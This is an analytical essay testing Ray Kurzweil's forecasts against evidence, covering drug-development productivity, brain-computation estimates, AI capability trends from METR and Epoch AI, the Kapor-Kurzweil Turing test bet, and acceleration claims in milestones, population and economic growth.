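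Olshansky told Popular Mechanics in November 2026 that escape velocity amounts to demographic voodoo. His critics mostly accept his data. In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article from the life-extension charity Lifespan.io, de Grey agrees that people won't gain more than another decade without fundamental breakthroughs against ageing, but objects that Olshansky's paper calls such breakthroughs "implausible" in its title without giving grounds. Mark Hamalainen of the Longevity Biotech Fellowship thinks the paper shows only what current research methods can achieve. Steven Austad, a biologist who bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to live to 150 had already been born, says the paper doesn't affect their bet, because both men assumed that living to 150 would take a breakthrough.

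Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research on ageing. Kurzweil agrees with both sides about the past, writing in Freethink's *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible* that most of the "low-hanging fruit has been picked". The dispute is about whether a break from the trend will come soon. The critics may well be right that a break is possible, but a forecaster can't predict its date by extending the trend.

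### More data and fewer drugs

Kurzweil expects AI to produce the break by finding drugs and testing them on simulated patients. If cheap information led directly to treatments, drug companies should already have become far more productive. In 2012 Jack Scannell, a pharmaceutical analyst, and his colleagues counted the new drugs that US regulators approved for each billion dollars companies spent on research, after inflation. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950, an eightyfold fall. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

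The tools had meanwhile improved. Chemists could make hundreds of times as many molecules a year, and sequencing machines were over a billion times faster than in the 1970s. Scannell's group offered several reasons why this hadn't helped. A new drug has to beat the good, cheap ones already on sale, and regulators demand more evidence than they used to. Companies may also have relied too much on screening huge numbers of molecules, which doesn't show whether blocking the chosen target will help a patient.

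In 2020 Scannell, Michael Ringel and others reported that the decline had ended around 2010 and productivity had begun to recover. They attributed this partly to better information about the causes of disease, including genetic evidence, so cheap sequencing may finally be helping drug development. But the recovery is modest, since US regulators approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024. At that rate approvals double about every eleven years, and productivity has grown more slowly because companies also raised their spending.

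One of Kurzweil's own examples shows that a drug can improve a measurement without helping patients. In 2006 he praised torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that raised "good" cholesterol and had done well in mid-stage trials. That December Pfizer stopped the final trial because more patients were dying on the drug than without it. Torcetrapib had raised good cholesterol as intended, but that was a poor guide to whether patients would live. A simulator built on the medical knowledge of 2006 would probably have predicted that the drug would work.

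Kurzweil thinks that by the end of the 2020s simulators will produce key safety and efficacy data in hours. They might rule out many bad drugs early. But developers have to check a simulator against real patients before anyone can trust it, and for a drug against ageing, that check would take years. Even fully understanding a disease's cause may not help patients quickly. In the 1950s, scientists traced sickle cell disease to a single altered building block in a protein, but US regulators did not approve the first gene therapies for it until 2023.

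### If AI doesn't need a copy of the brain

Kurzweil once presented brain science as indispensable, saying in a tompeters.com interview that without the brain's principles of operation, "we'll just have very fast calculators". Engineers have since built AI systems that write, program and hold conversations by training neural networks on huge collections of text, without brain scans. They borrowed some early ideas from neuroscience but didn't wait for models of several hundred brain regions. The 2029 forecast no longer seems to depend on brain scanning.

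Dropping the brain route changes Kurzweil's argument, but whether the change weakens the argument depends on which conclusion is being tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2005 the brain route had a 60 percent chance of producing human-level AI by 2029 and the text route had an independent 30 percent chance. The chance that at least one would succeed was then 72 percent. Losing the brain route cuts this to 30 percent, but if progress with text then raises it to 80 percent, human-level AI by 2029 is more likely than it was in 2005. Kurzweil deserves some credit here, because he had already described the text route in 2001.

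Kurzweil gave no separate timetable for that route, though. He was confident that software would be ready by the late 2020s because he expected brain scanning to improve faster than it has. Its slow progress also counts against the claim that every information technology doubles about yearly. Genome sequencing came close to that rate for two decades while brain recording improved far more slowly, so a forecaster can't assume the faster rate for a technology with no track record, such as nanobots.

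Kurzweil's 2045 merger of people and machines still requires engineers to read signals from living brains and send signals back. He originally expected brain science to produce AI, but in the 2024 extract he expects the digital part of our thinking to become powerful enough "to fully understand, model, and simulate the biological portion" in the mid-2040s. If AI is late, the merger will probably be late too. If AI is on time, it could design better probes and analyse recordings much faster, but surgeons would still have to leave an implant in a person's head for ten years to find out whether it is safe for that long.

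## From computing power to human-level AI by 2029

Engineers have built capable AI without copying the brain, so Kurzweil's 2029 date now rests on the simpler inference that a machine will match a person if computing is cheap enough and the software comes from some other source. Kurzweil still uses the brain to decide how much computing is enough.

### How much computing a brain is worth

Kurzweil has lowered his estimate of the brain's capacity twice. In 2001 it was 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In his 2005 book he collected estimates from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ and chose the highest to be cautious. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2020, according to a review on the website Fourmilab. In his 2024 book he uses about 10¹⁴.

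The figure has therefore fallen 200-fold, or between seven and eight halvings. If computing per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, as in Epoch AI's series for AI chips, that change alone brings the crossing date forward by thirteen years. Per $1,000, the RX 7600 graphics card fell far short of the 2001 target but came close to the 2024 one. The lower figure may well be the better estimate, since neurons fire perhaps once a second on average, while the 2001 calculation assumed 200 operations a second at every connection. But Kurzweil's old price forecasts have to be scored against the targets he set at the time.

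Counting events in the brain may also overstate the computing needed, because a computer might do the same job with fewer steps. In his 2002 essay defending his side of a bet on the Turing test, Kurzweil cited Lloyd Watts, an engineer who had modelled parts of the human auditory system. Watts's programs needed roughly a thousandth of the computing that the neurons could theoretically perform. The same saving across the whole brain would reduce the essay's estimate from 2 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹³ calculations per second, so the essay supports either figure as a target. A gaming card nearly offered the lower figure per $1,000 in 2019.

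The most thorough review of the question is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. He compared four methods:

- Count the brain's connections and signals, and estimate the arithmetic needed to imitate each one.
- Take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, such as the retina, and scale up the computer's needs.
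- Work out the most computing that the laws of physics allow on the brain's energy supply of about 20 watts.
- Estimate how much information the brain's parts can send each other.

The first method gave him a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ was enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10 percent. He was assuming the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

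The table shows when $1,000 would buy each of these capacities. It starts from the RX 7600's 80 trillion 32-bit operations per second per $1,000 and uses two doubling times, Epoch's 1.7 years and the sixteen months Kurzweil reports.

| Operations per second | Whose figure | Doubling every 1.7 years | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Carlsmith, low end of the range | 2018 | 2019 |
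| 10¹⁴ | Kurzweil, 2024 | 2024 | 2024 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 2030 | 2028 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2035 | 2033 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, 2001 | 2037 | 2034 |
| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, high end of the range | 2041 | 2037 |
| 10²¹ | Carlsmith, very probably enough | 2064 | 2055 |

At the slower pace, Carlsmith's main range alone spreads the crossing date over 23 years. A hundredfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by eleven years at that pace, compared with the six Kurzweil reckoned. Counting 4-bit operations instead of 32-bit ones could make every date up to eight or nine years earlier. A forecaster can therefore defend an estimate that puts the crossing in 2029, but could just as easily defend one that puts it in 2018 or 2041.

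The $1,000 budget is also a problem, because the companies trying to build human-level AI spend billions. Kurzweil notes that by 2023 Google was offering a system that could perform about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. He calls it a virtual machine, but Google gave that figure for a large cluster of virtual machines. The figure is more than a thousand times his 2001 target, yet no human-level AI appeared. In the bet, he had predicted that ordinary silicon circuits would reach that target before 2020, but he didn't name a price. He was right on those terms, because the fastest supercomputer passed the target in 2013.

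Running a trained system also differs from training it. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform about 10²⁴ in thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twenty times as many, 2 × 10²⁵, to train GPT-4, its 2023 language model. GPT-4 could do some things no person can, but it couldn't do everything an educated thirty-year-old can. A person also starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and nobody knows how much computing to count for that. We can therefore use hardware comparisons to estimate when a brain-sized computation will become affordable, but not when somebody will know what software to run.

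### Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft and founder of a brain research institute, attacked the software step in an article with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and Allen saw three ways to get it:

1. Scientists could understand the brain in detail.
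2. Engineers could duplicate a brain from scans.
3. Researchers could create something equivalent from scratch.

He thought none of these would happen by 2045. Brain science would have to speed up enormously, but its discoveries come irregularly, and he saw no sign of exponential growth. Duplicating a brain would also require understanding how its parts behave, which a scan doesn't show. He thought AI research was also far from its goal and not improving exponentially.

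Allen attributed slow progress to a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to take the next step. A passage from the article, quoted in *The Complexity Brake*, a post on the economist Arnold Kling's blog, contrasts a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain, where evolution shaped each structure for a particular job. If Allen was right, tools could improve exponentially while understanding advanced slowly.

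In *Kurzweil responds*, published a week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book and cited only the 2001 essay. He argued that software had improved measurably, citing a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also returned to his argument from the small size of the genome, adding that the cortex repeats the same patterns many times.

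The planning example shows that algorithms can improve faster than hardware, but only on a problem that mathematicians had already defined exactly. Nobody had a comparable definition of intelligence. The genome argument is stronger than its critics allowed, but it proves less than Kurzweil wanted, because a short recipe can produce something that nobody understands. For example, programmers can write the core of a language model's training procedure in a few thousand lines, but no one can fully explain what the finished network does.

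Developments since 2011 support Allen's view of neuroscience and Kurzweil's view of AI. No one has duplicated a human brain, but researchers have made rapid progress on Allen's third route without the understanding he thought they needed. Kurzweil wrongly expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain, while Allen underestimated what AI research could achieve without a similar advance in theory.

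In his 2024 book, Kurzweil says neural networks make this possible because they allow you to "solve problems without understanding them". He contrasts them with older AI programs built from hand-written rules, which ran into what he calls a complexity ceiling. A set of n rules has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, any of which might go wrong, so ten rules give 1,023 and a hundred give more than 10³⁰. Past some point, adding a rule to fix one error is likely to cause several more. This is much like Allen's brake, except that it slows people who write rules rather than people who study brains. Neural networks avoid the ceiling because they are trained, so nobody has to write the rules.

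Allen's prediction concerned 2045, so it hasn't failed yet. Networks could still reach a limit that only a better theory would overcome. Allen claimed that progress was slow and that there was far to go, but AI Impacts pointed out that neither claim shows that AI won't arrive by a particular date. To settle that, someone would need to measure AI's progress and determine where human level lies on the same scale.

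### Whether AI progress now has a measure

Researchers can measure AI's progress much better now than they could in 2011. They have three kinds of evidence for the step from hardware to intelligence, none of which Kurzweil had when he chose 2029.

The most direct concerns how computing affects training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and measured how badly each predicted the next piece of text. The error, called the loss, fell smoothly as they used more computing:

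loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here C is the amount of computing used in training, assuming researchers divide it well between the model's size and the amount of text. Ten times as much computing therefore lowers the loss by about 11 percent. This gave developers a reason to expect larger models to perform better, but they can't predict from a lower loss which jobs a model will be able to do.

METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, measures jobs directly. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

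chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

In this formula, t is the time a person needs to do the task, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which its chance of success is one half.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026 it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that.

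Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers more kinds of work. Epoch combines results from many tests by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability, which lets it compare models that never took the same test. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship, scored 167 in September 2026. The best score has recently risen by about 14 or 15 points a year. But the units are arbitrary, and no score is defined as human level. A forecaster who extends the trend to 2029 gets a score of around 200 or a little more, but still doesn't know whether a machine with that score could do a nurse's paperwork or run a company.

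METR's scale at least measures tasks in human working time. A working month is about 167 hours, five doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.5. A model would reach it in early 2027 at 89 days per doubling, or in the summer of 2028 at 196 days, both before 2029. But METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually score, so success on them wouldn't show that a model could handle office politics or a client who keeps changing his mind. A model with a one-month horizon would also fail half of its month-long tasks, and METR finds that horizons are much shorter at higher success rates.

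Kurzweil's price curve predicted neither trend. The horizon grew at least 270-fold between GPT-4's release and the measurement of Mythos Preview three years later. At Epoch's rate, computing per dollar grows about 3.4-fold in three years. Kurzweil never gave a formula for turning one into the other, and any formula fitted now would be based on results already known. The timing doesn't match either. Epoch finds that its index began to rise about 90 percent faster around April 2024, but computing per dollar hardly improved between early 2023 and mid-2024.

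Cheaper chips contributed to recent AI progress, but they weren't the main cause. In 2024 Epoch estimated that the computing developers used to train their leading models was growing four to five times a year, or a little over two doublings. With price-performance doubling every 1.7 years, lower prices account for about 0.6 of a doubling a year, and higher spending and longer training runs account for the other 1.6. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which adds another 1.5 doublings a year. On these rough figures, price-performance accounts for about a sixth of the total growth.

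Kurzweil expected spending to rise and software to improve, so his general account seems to hold up better than his chart. But METR's and Epoch's trends are separate evidence for fast AI progress. If companies kept spending more, those trends could continue even if chip prices stalled. They could also stop while prices kept falling, if companies ran out of money, training data or good ideas.

### The bet of 2002

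Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor agreed on a test of the 2029 forecast long before these measures existed. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group he helped found. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

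Kapor argued that most human knowledge comes from having a body, emotions and a life among other people, and that much of it never gets written down. He thought a machine that learned from books would lack this knowledge, and a clever judge would find the gaps. He accepted that a machine might score perfectly on an exam, so today's high test scores wouldn't have surprised him much. Kurzweil replied that responding well to emotion is the most complex thing people do, but that the brain does it by processing information, as a machine could. He also claimed that a machine would need fully human intelligence to pass a properly designed test, whatever tricks it used.

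In the rules, Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, describes each trial as follows:

1. A committee of three people chooses three judges and three human candidates, called foils, whom the judges must not know. Each bettor fills one committee seat, and those two members choose the third.
2. Every judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours each. The three judges therefore conduct 24 hours of interviews between them.
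3. Every judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human.
4. Every judge ranks the four candidates from least human to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the foils.

The computer has to meet both pass marks. It has to invent a life story, because telling the truth would make it fail, and two hours is plenty of time to catch contradictions in that story. The foils may lie about their lives too, so a strange answer is a less useful clue. Kurzweil says these rules make the test much harder than other versions, and he seems to be right.

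They may even be too strict for a machine that is indistinguishable from a person. Suppose the judges can't tell the computer from the foils, so they rank the candidates at random and call the lowest-ranked one the machine. The computer would then have a 9/16 chance, or about 56 percent, of meeting both marks in a single trial, so it would fail about 44 percent of the time.

Repeating the trial could solve this problem, but the rules don't specify how to combine the results. They require at least three trials in each session but state the pass marks as though there were only one. The same impostor would have a 92 percent chance of passing at least one of three trials, a 59 percent chance of passing at least two, and an 18 percent chance of passing all three. Unless the committee chooses a method before the final session, who wins the $20,000 could depend more on how the results are combined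 than on how the machine performs.

The committee also has to deal with an outdated requirement that the judges and foils be people whose intelligence has not "been enhanced through the use of machine (i.e., nonbiological) intelligence", even by an external computer. In 2002 this excluded cyborgs, but read strictly today, it could also exclude anyone who regularly thinks with the help of a chatbot. Kurzweil and Kapor can fix this because the rules let them change terms that prove infeasible. The rules also don't specify how much the judges should know about AI, although an expert in the weaknesses of language models would be much harder to fool than a novelist.

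The bet is still open. Kurzweil can call for an early test session if he raises the money, and he wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. Otherwise the Long Now Foundation must hold a final session in 2029. In 2014, the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reports that Kurzweil did not claim the money. He expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and published his own conversation with the program to show how badly it did.

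### What five minutes can show

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, make a more serious claim in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their judges, students and paid online volunteers, chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the human 73 percent of the time. They chose Meta's LLaMa 3.1 in 56 percent of cases, which is too close to an even split to show a difference.

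Those scores depended on a prompt that told the models to act like a shy young person who used internet slang. Without it, GPT-4.5 won only 36 percent of its games. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns a user's statements into questions, won 23 percent. These results weaken Kurzweil's claim that tricks can't pass the test, but only for short tests, because he was talking about a properly designed test.

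Sharon Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025) when they removed the time limit. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, and all but one of their participants identified it correctly. Since both the model and the rules differed, we can't tell how much of the gap came from the extra time.

| Test | Length of conversation | Pass mark | Result |
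|---|---|---|---|
| London contest, 2014 | 5 minutes | Fool 30 percent of judges | Eugene Goostman fooled 33 percent |
| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | 5 minutes, shared between a person and a machine | Judges choose the machine about half the time or more | GPT-4.5 chosen in 73 percent of games |
| Temtsin and colleagues, 2025 | No limit | Judges can't reliably identify the machine | All but one identified GPT-4 Turbo |
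| Kapor and Kurzweil, due by 2029 | 2 hours with each candidate | Fool two judges of three and match two foils in rank | Not yet decided |

In Jones and Bergen's games, people exchanged a median of only eight messages. That is enough to show that a machine trained on text can make convincing small talk, which counts against Kapor's prediction that book learning would fail. But eight messages are too few to test whether the machine remembers what it said an hour ago, or whether its account of childhood stays consistent under questioning. Today's models are far better than GPT-4.5, but nobody has shown that one can pass the bet's test.

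### What counts as human-level

Even a clear win for Kurzweil would prove less than his recent statements require, because a machine that converses brilliantly might pass the test without being able to keep a company's accounts for a year. The test rewards acting like a person, so a machine must hide its abilities to pass. As Kurzweil observes, one that solved any mathematics problem instantly would give itself away. A system could therefore fail the test even if it were far better than people at most work.

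Performance across professions is a tougher standard and closer to Kurzweil's current demand for expertise in thousands of fields. He hasn't published terms for testing this version. A tester would need to choose the professions, decide whether the machine must match an average worker or an expert, and set how long it must work without help. Failure in one profession might refute the claim, but it might not if Kurzweil meant only most professions.

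A third standard is AI that can do research. It is narrower than performance in every profession, but a system that met it could matter more because it might help to build its successors. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished papers to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both resulting studies. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that AI now finds it easier to write and run experiments than to judge which results are worthwhile.

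A machine could therefore win Kurzweil his bet in 2029 and still fall short of the professional standard. AI could also transform research before any machine can pass a two-hour interview with a suspicious judge, though this seems less likely.

### When forecasters expect it

Current forecasts differ largely because of these definitions. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has separate questions for several of the definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments).

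| Who and when | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2025 | An AI passes the test in the Kapor bet before 2030 | 85 percent |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | An AI passes a long Turing test with well-informed judges who try to expose it | Median May 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes an easier Turing test, does well on two written tests and learns a difficult video game | August 2028 |
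| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI: one system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

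The 85 percent comes from Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, which 525 people had answered. In July 2025, a separate prediction market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, put Kurzweil's chance of winning at only 60 percent. Only the test that the Long Now Foundation arranges counts in that market, so traders had to consider the committee's choices as well as the machine's abilities.

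The two forecasts from October 2025 seem inconsistent. A median date of May 2029 for a machine passing a long, hostile Turing test implies little more than an even chance of that happening by the end of the year. Yet forecasters gave a machine an 85 percent chance of passing the bet's test, which also involves long interviews. They may have expected the committee to choose gentler judges, or different people may have answered the two questions.

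In his 2024 book, Kurzweil cites Metaculus forecasts as support, saying they had moved from the 2040s or 2050s to his own date of 2029 by May 2022, and had since gone as early as 2026. The forecasts he cites seem to match the question about weakly general AI, which sets a much easier standard than the one he uses now. Forecasters have moved towards him on conversation and exams, but the July 2026 median for general AI is still about three years after his date.

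The institute's experts are further from Kurzweil's date of 2029 than their median of 2050 suggests. They gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AI had met the definition, and 2050 is their median date assuming that happens. This implies a chance of half of 80 percent, or very roughly 40 percent, that it happens by 2050, and a much smaller chance that it happens by 2029.

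## Whether acceleration towards 2045 leaves measurable signs

Kurzweil's date for the singularity is nineteen years away, but his law of accelerating returns implies that change is already speeding up. Researchers have looked for that acceleration in lists of historical milestones, human population figures, national accounts and the output of AI laboratories.

### Counting milestones

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil plotted major events from the first living things to the personal computer. His chart shows each event's age on the horizontal axis and the number of years until the next event on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, because the gaps between events shrink from hundreds of millions of years to decades. The biologist PZ Myers complained that Kurzweil had picked the events to suit the line. Kurzweil's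 answer was a second chart, which pooled fifteen lists by other people, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and sloped in much the same way.

Much of that material came from Theodore Modis, who rejects the singularity on the basis of logistic curves. For a 2002 paper, he collected thirteen lists and grouped events that several lists placed close together into 28 milestones. The last, in about 1995, combined the internet with the sequencing of the human genome. He treated all 28 as equally important, and defined importance as the amount of change an event brought multiplied by the time until the next one. Much of the result follows from this definition, because if importance is constant, a shorter gap means greater change, whatever happened during it.

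Modis fitted two curves to the milestones. The exponential curve implied about three more by 2020. The logistic curve implied none until the 2030s and increasingly long gaps after that, and Modis thought it was the better forecast. The predictions differ enough that we should know by now which was right, but nobody can say how many milestones have occurred since 2000, because Modis's method has no rule for recognising one when it happens. Smartphones, gene editing and large language models could count as three, but a sceptic could reply that none of them is as important as the taming of fire.

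Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history, reanalysed the same milestones in 2018 and found that a hyperbola fits them:

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003

Here t is the calendar year, and the formula reaches infinity in 2029. Each interval between milestones takes up about 39 percent of the time left until then, so the next five milestones after 1995 should have come in roughly 2008, 2016, 2021, 2024 and 2026. Korotayev thinks 2029 marks a turning point after which change will slow down, not a moment when its rate becomes infinite. The three writers drew different conclusions from the same set of events. Kurzweil inferred continued acceleration, Modis a slowdown that had already begun, and Korotayev a slowdown that starts around 2029.

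The hyperbola accounts for more than 99 percent of the variation in the data, but this is not strong support for its date, because most of the milestones are so old that they hardly affect it. Moving the date from 2029 to 2060 puts an event of 10,000 years ago only 0.3 percent further from the singularity, but the 1995 milestone 91 percent further. The date therefore depends on the last few events, whose importance is hardest to judge.

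People also remember recent events best. Suppose a compiler lists equal numbers of events from 10 to 100 years ago, 100 to 1,000 years ago, and 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. The number of listed events per year is then inversely proportional to their age, which gives a hyperbola that reaches infinity on the day the compiler writes the list. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, similarly argued that Kurzweil's chart would have pointed to an imminent singularity at any date in the past, because it measures time back from the present. A scholar in 1525 could have listed the printing press, Columbus's voyage, Luther's protest and the first voyage round the world, with gaps of about 40, 25 and 5 years between them.

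In 2006 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber drew up his own list of milestones, with gaps that halved towards a date of about 2040. He then suggested that the pattern might come from the way people allocate memory to the past. Historians could check this with lists that people wrote in 1800 or 1900. If those lists also point to singularities soon after they were written, the acceleration comes from how people compile the lists. Until someone does that check, neither acceleration in the milestones nor its absence is much evidence about Kurzweil's date.

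### The population formula that ended in 2026

Counting people avoids these problems because everyone agrees on what to count. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a growth formula in *Science* under which the world's population reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

They reasoned that animals compete for food, so crowding usually slows their growth, but that people can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might therefore be better at overcoming hunger and disease, and grow faster. They assumed that the growth rate rises with the population N:

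dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

The constants a₀ and k have to come from data. They used 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found a k of 0.99, so the growth rate was almost proportional to the number of people. The solution is a hyperbola:

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The fit gave the final date to within plus or minus five and a half years, so the exact day was a joke. That day was von Foerster's 115th birthday, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*.

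IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says that the formula was closer to the truth in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and that the population began to fall behind it around 1993. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, a talk abstract by the mathematician Willms, says the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. These accounts hardly conflict, because the population and the formula's curve cross at about that time. The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations figures.

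| Year | Population by the formula | Real population | Yearly growth by the formula | Real yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 billion | 3.3 billion | 1.6% | About 2.1% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | About 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | About 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | About 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | About 1% |

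For 2020, the formula gives more than three times the real population. Even with its final date moved to the late end of the margin and nothing else changed, it gives about 15 billion.

The last two columns show the failure much earlier. The formula requires the growth rate to keep rising, but UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that growth peaked in the early 1960s. Anyone who checked only the totals could have believed the formula for another thirty years. A test of acceleration should measure whether the rate is rising, not whether the total still fits the curve. Kurzweil's claim that the doubling time of computing keeps getting shorter fails this test, though many of his charts still go up.

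Von Foerster and his colleagues also tried a kind of hindcast, calculating that Charlemagne, with the population estimates he could have had, would have predicted the final date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The errors shrank, but all three tests came from the period when the feedback still worked, so they couldn't show that it would stop. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that the feedback stopped because families chose to have fewer children after better medicine and hygiene, which had driven the growth, kept more of them alive. Origo adds that the UN now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

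The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung, says the mistake was to turn temporary demographic changes into timeless universal laws. He doesn't fault the mathematics. Popper made the same complaint about treating trends as laws.

The failure doesn't refute Kurzweil's forecast, which never relied on births. It might suggest how acceleration could resume. Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) describes a loop in which more people had more ideas, and better technology then supported more people. The loop stopped when prosperity no longer produced larger families. Alexander thinks AI might restart it, because an AI company can turn money directly into researchers.

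The economist David Roodman looked for the same loop in economic output instead of population. In 2020 he fitted a model of accelerating growth with random shocks to 12,000 years of estimates for the world economy. His median date for infinite output was 2047, close to Kurzweil's 2045, but he also found that growth in recent decades had been slower than his model predicted. A commenter in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* argues that Roodman's model leaves out the tendency of slow periods to persist, and that this alone should push the date back by at least 20 to 40 years.

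### Six signs in the economy

Roodman's model does little to explain how growth would accelerate. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed a mechanism and listed the signs it should leave in national accounts. He had circulated drafts since 2015, and the 2017 draft describes the model in detail. He defines the singularity as the time when the economy grows by more than 20 percent a year, fast enough to double in under four years.

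Cheap computing doesn't make the whole economy grow quickly by itself, because, as he puts it, people can't eat the output of their iPhones. In his model two inputs produce everything: labour, which grows slowly, and information capital, meaning computers and software, which improves rapidly. Output grows according to this rule:

growth of output = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

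"Effective" capital measures the quality of machines as well as their number, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If α is a third, rapid progress in machines adds only a third as much to economic growth as it adds to the growth of effective capital.

Whether capital's share of income, α, rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily businesses replace workers with machines when machines get relatively cheaper. If the elasticity is above one, a 10 percent fall in the relative cost of machines leads businesses to use over 10 percent more of them per worker, so capital's share grows and eventually approaches 100 percent. Machines then produce almost all output, and businesses invest part of it in more and better machines, so the growth rate keeps rising. If the elasticity is below one, capital's share shrinks towards zero, and even vastly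 better computers eventually stop affecting growth.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, an elasticity of substitution between machines and labour of 1.25, and machines that improve by 10 percent a year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are also growing by 200 percent a year, because workers receive a tiny share of an enormous output.

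The timing is very sensitive to the elasticity. In the standard version of this model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity. For capital's share to go from a third to 80 percent, the ratio has to rise eightfold, from 0.5 to 4. At an elasticity of 1.25, the power is 0.2, so this would take 8⁵, or about 33,000, times as much effective capital per worker. At an elasticity of 1.1, it would take 8¹¹, or more than eight billion, times as much.

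The 2017 draft tests six signs against American data:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Close to one, and too uncertain to place on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Failed |
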